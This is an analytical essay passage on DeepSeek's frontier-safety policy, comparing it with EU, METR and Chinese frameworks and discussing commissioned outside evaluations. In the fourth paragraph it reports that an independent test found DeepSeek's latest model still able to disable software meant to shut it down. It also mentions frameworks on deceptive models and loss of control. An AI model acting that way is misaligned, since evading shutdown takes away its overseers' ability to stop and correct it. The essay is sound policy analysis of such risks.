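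Much of DeepSeek's policy resembles foreign practice. "Systemic risk" is the EU's legal term, and the policy's four areas are almost exactly the four that the European Code of Practice requires developers to assess. The comparison with open models also has a precedent. An earlier version of the framework text from METR (2025), dated August 2025, exempts a model from a set of security measures if it is weaker than at least one open-weight model on the market. By contrast, the 31 risks in China's official test for chatbots are mostly about content.

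DeepSeek may have copied this material for several reasons. If its newest models cross the AI Act's computing threshold and it offers them in Europe, it has legal duties there, which would be coercion by a foreign market. It may want to attract foreign business customers who ask for such a policy, which would be competition. Or its staff may regard the European and American frameworks as the proper way to do the job, which would be emulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had paused or delayed training for safety reasons in November, but DeepSeek probably started writing its policy before then.

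The company could also have copied Chinese frameworks. The standards committee TC260 described deceptive models and loss of control in its September framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a second edition of their own framework for frontier risks in July. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a company in a state-led economy adopted a policy close to those of its foreign peers, but not that it took the policy directly from them.

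DeepSeek has also started to use outside evaluators. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, for a fee agreed in advance regardless of the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and says DeepSeek had no chance to revise or veto the findings. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model better controlled than earlier ones but still able to disable software meant to shut it down.

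This is some evidence against the prediction that independent auditors would lose business in a state-led economy. It is limited because Concordia AI tested a model but did not check whether DeepSeek follows its own policy. The policy is also very new, and it would be much stronger evidence if the committee held back an L3 model's weights while a Chinese rival published a similar model.
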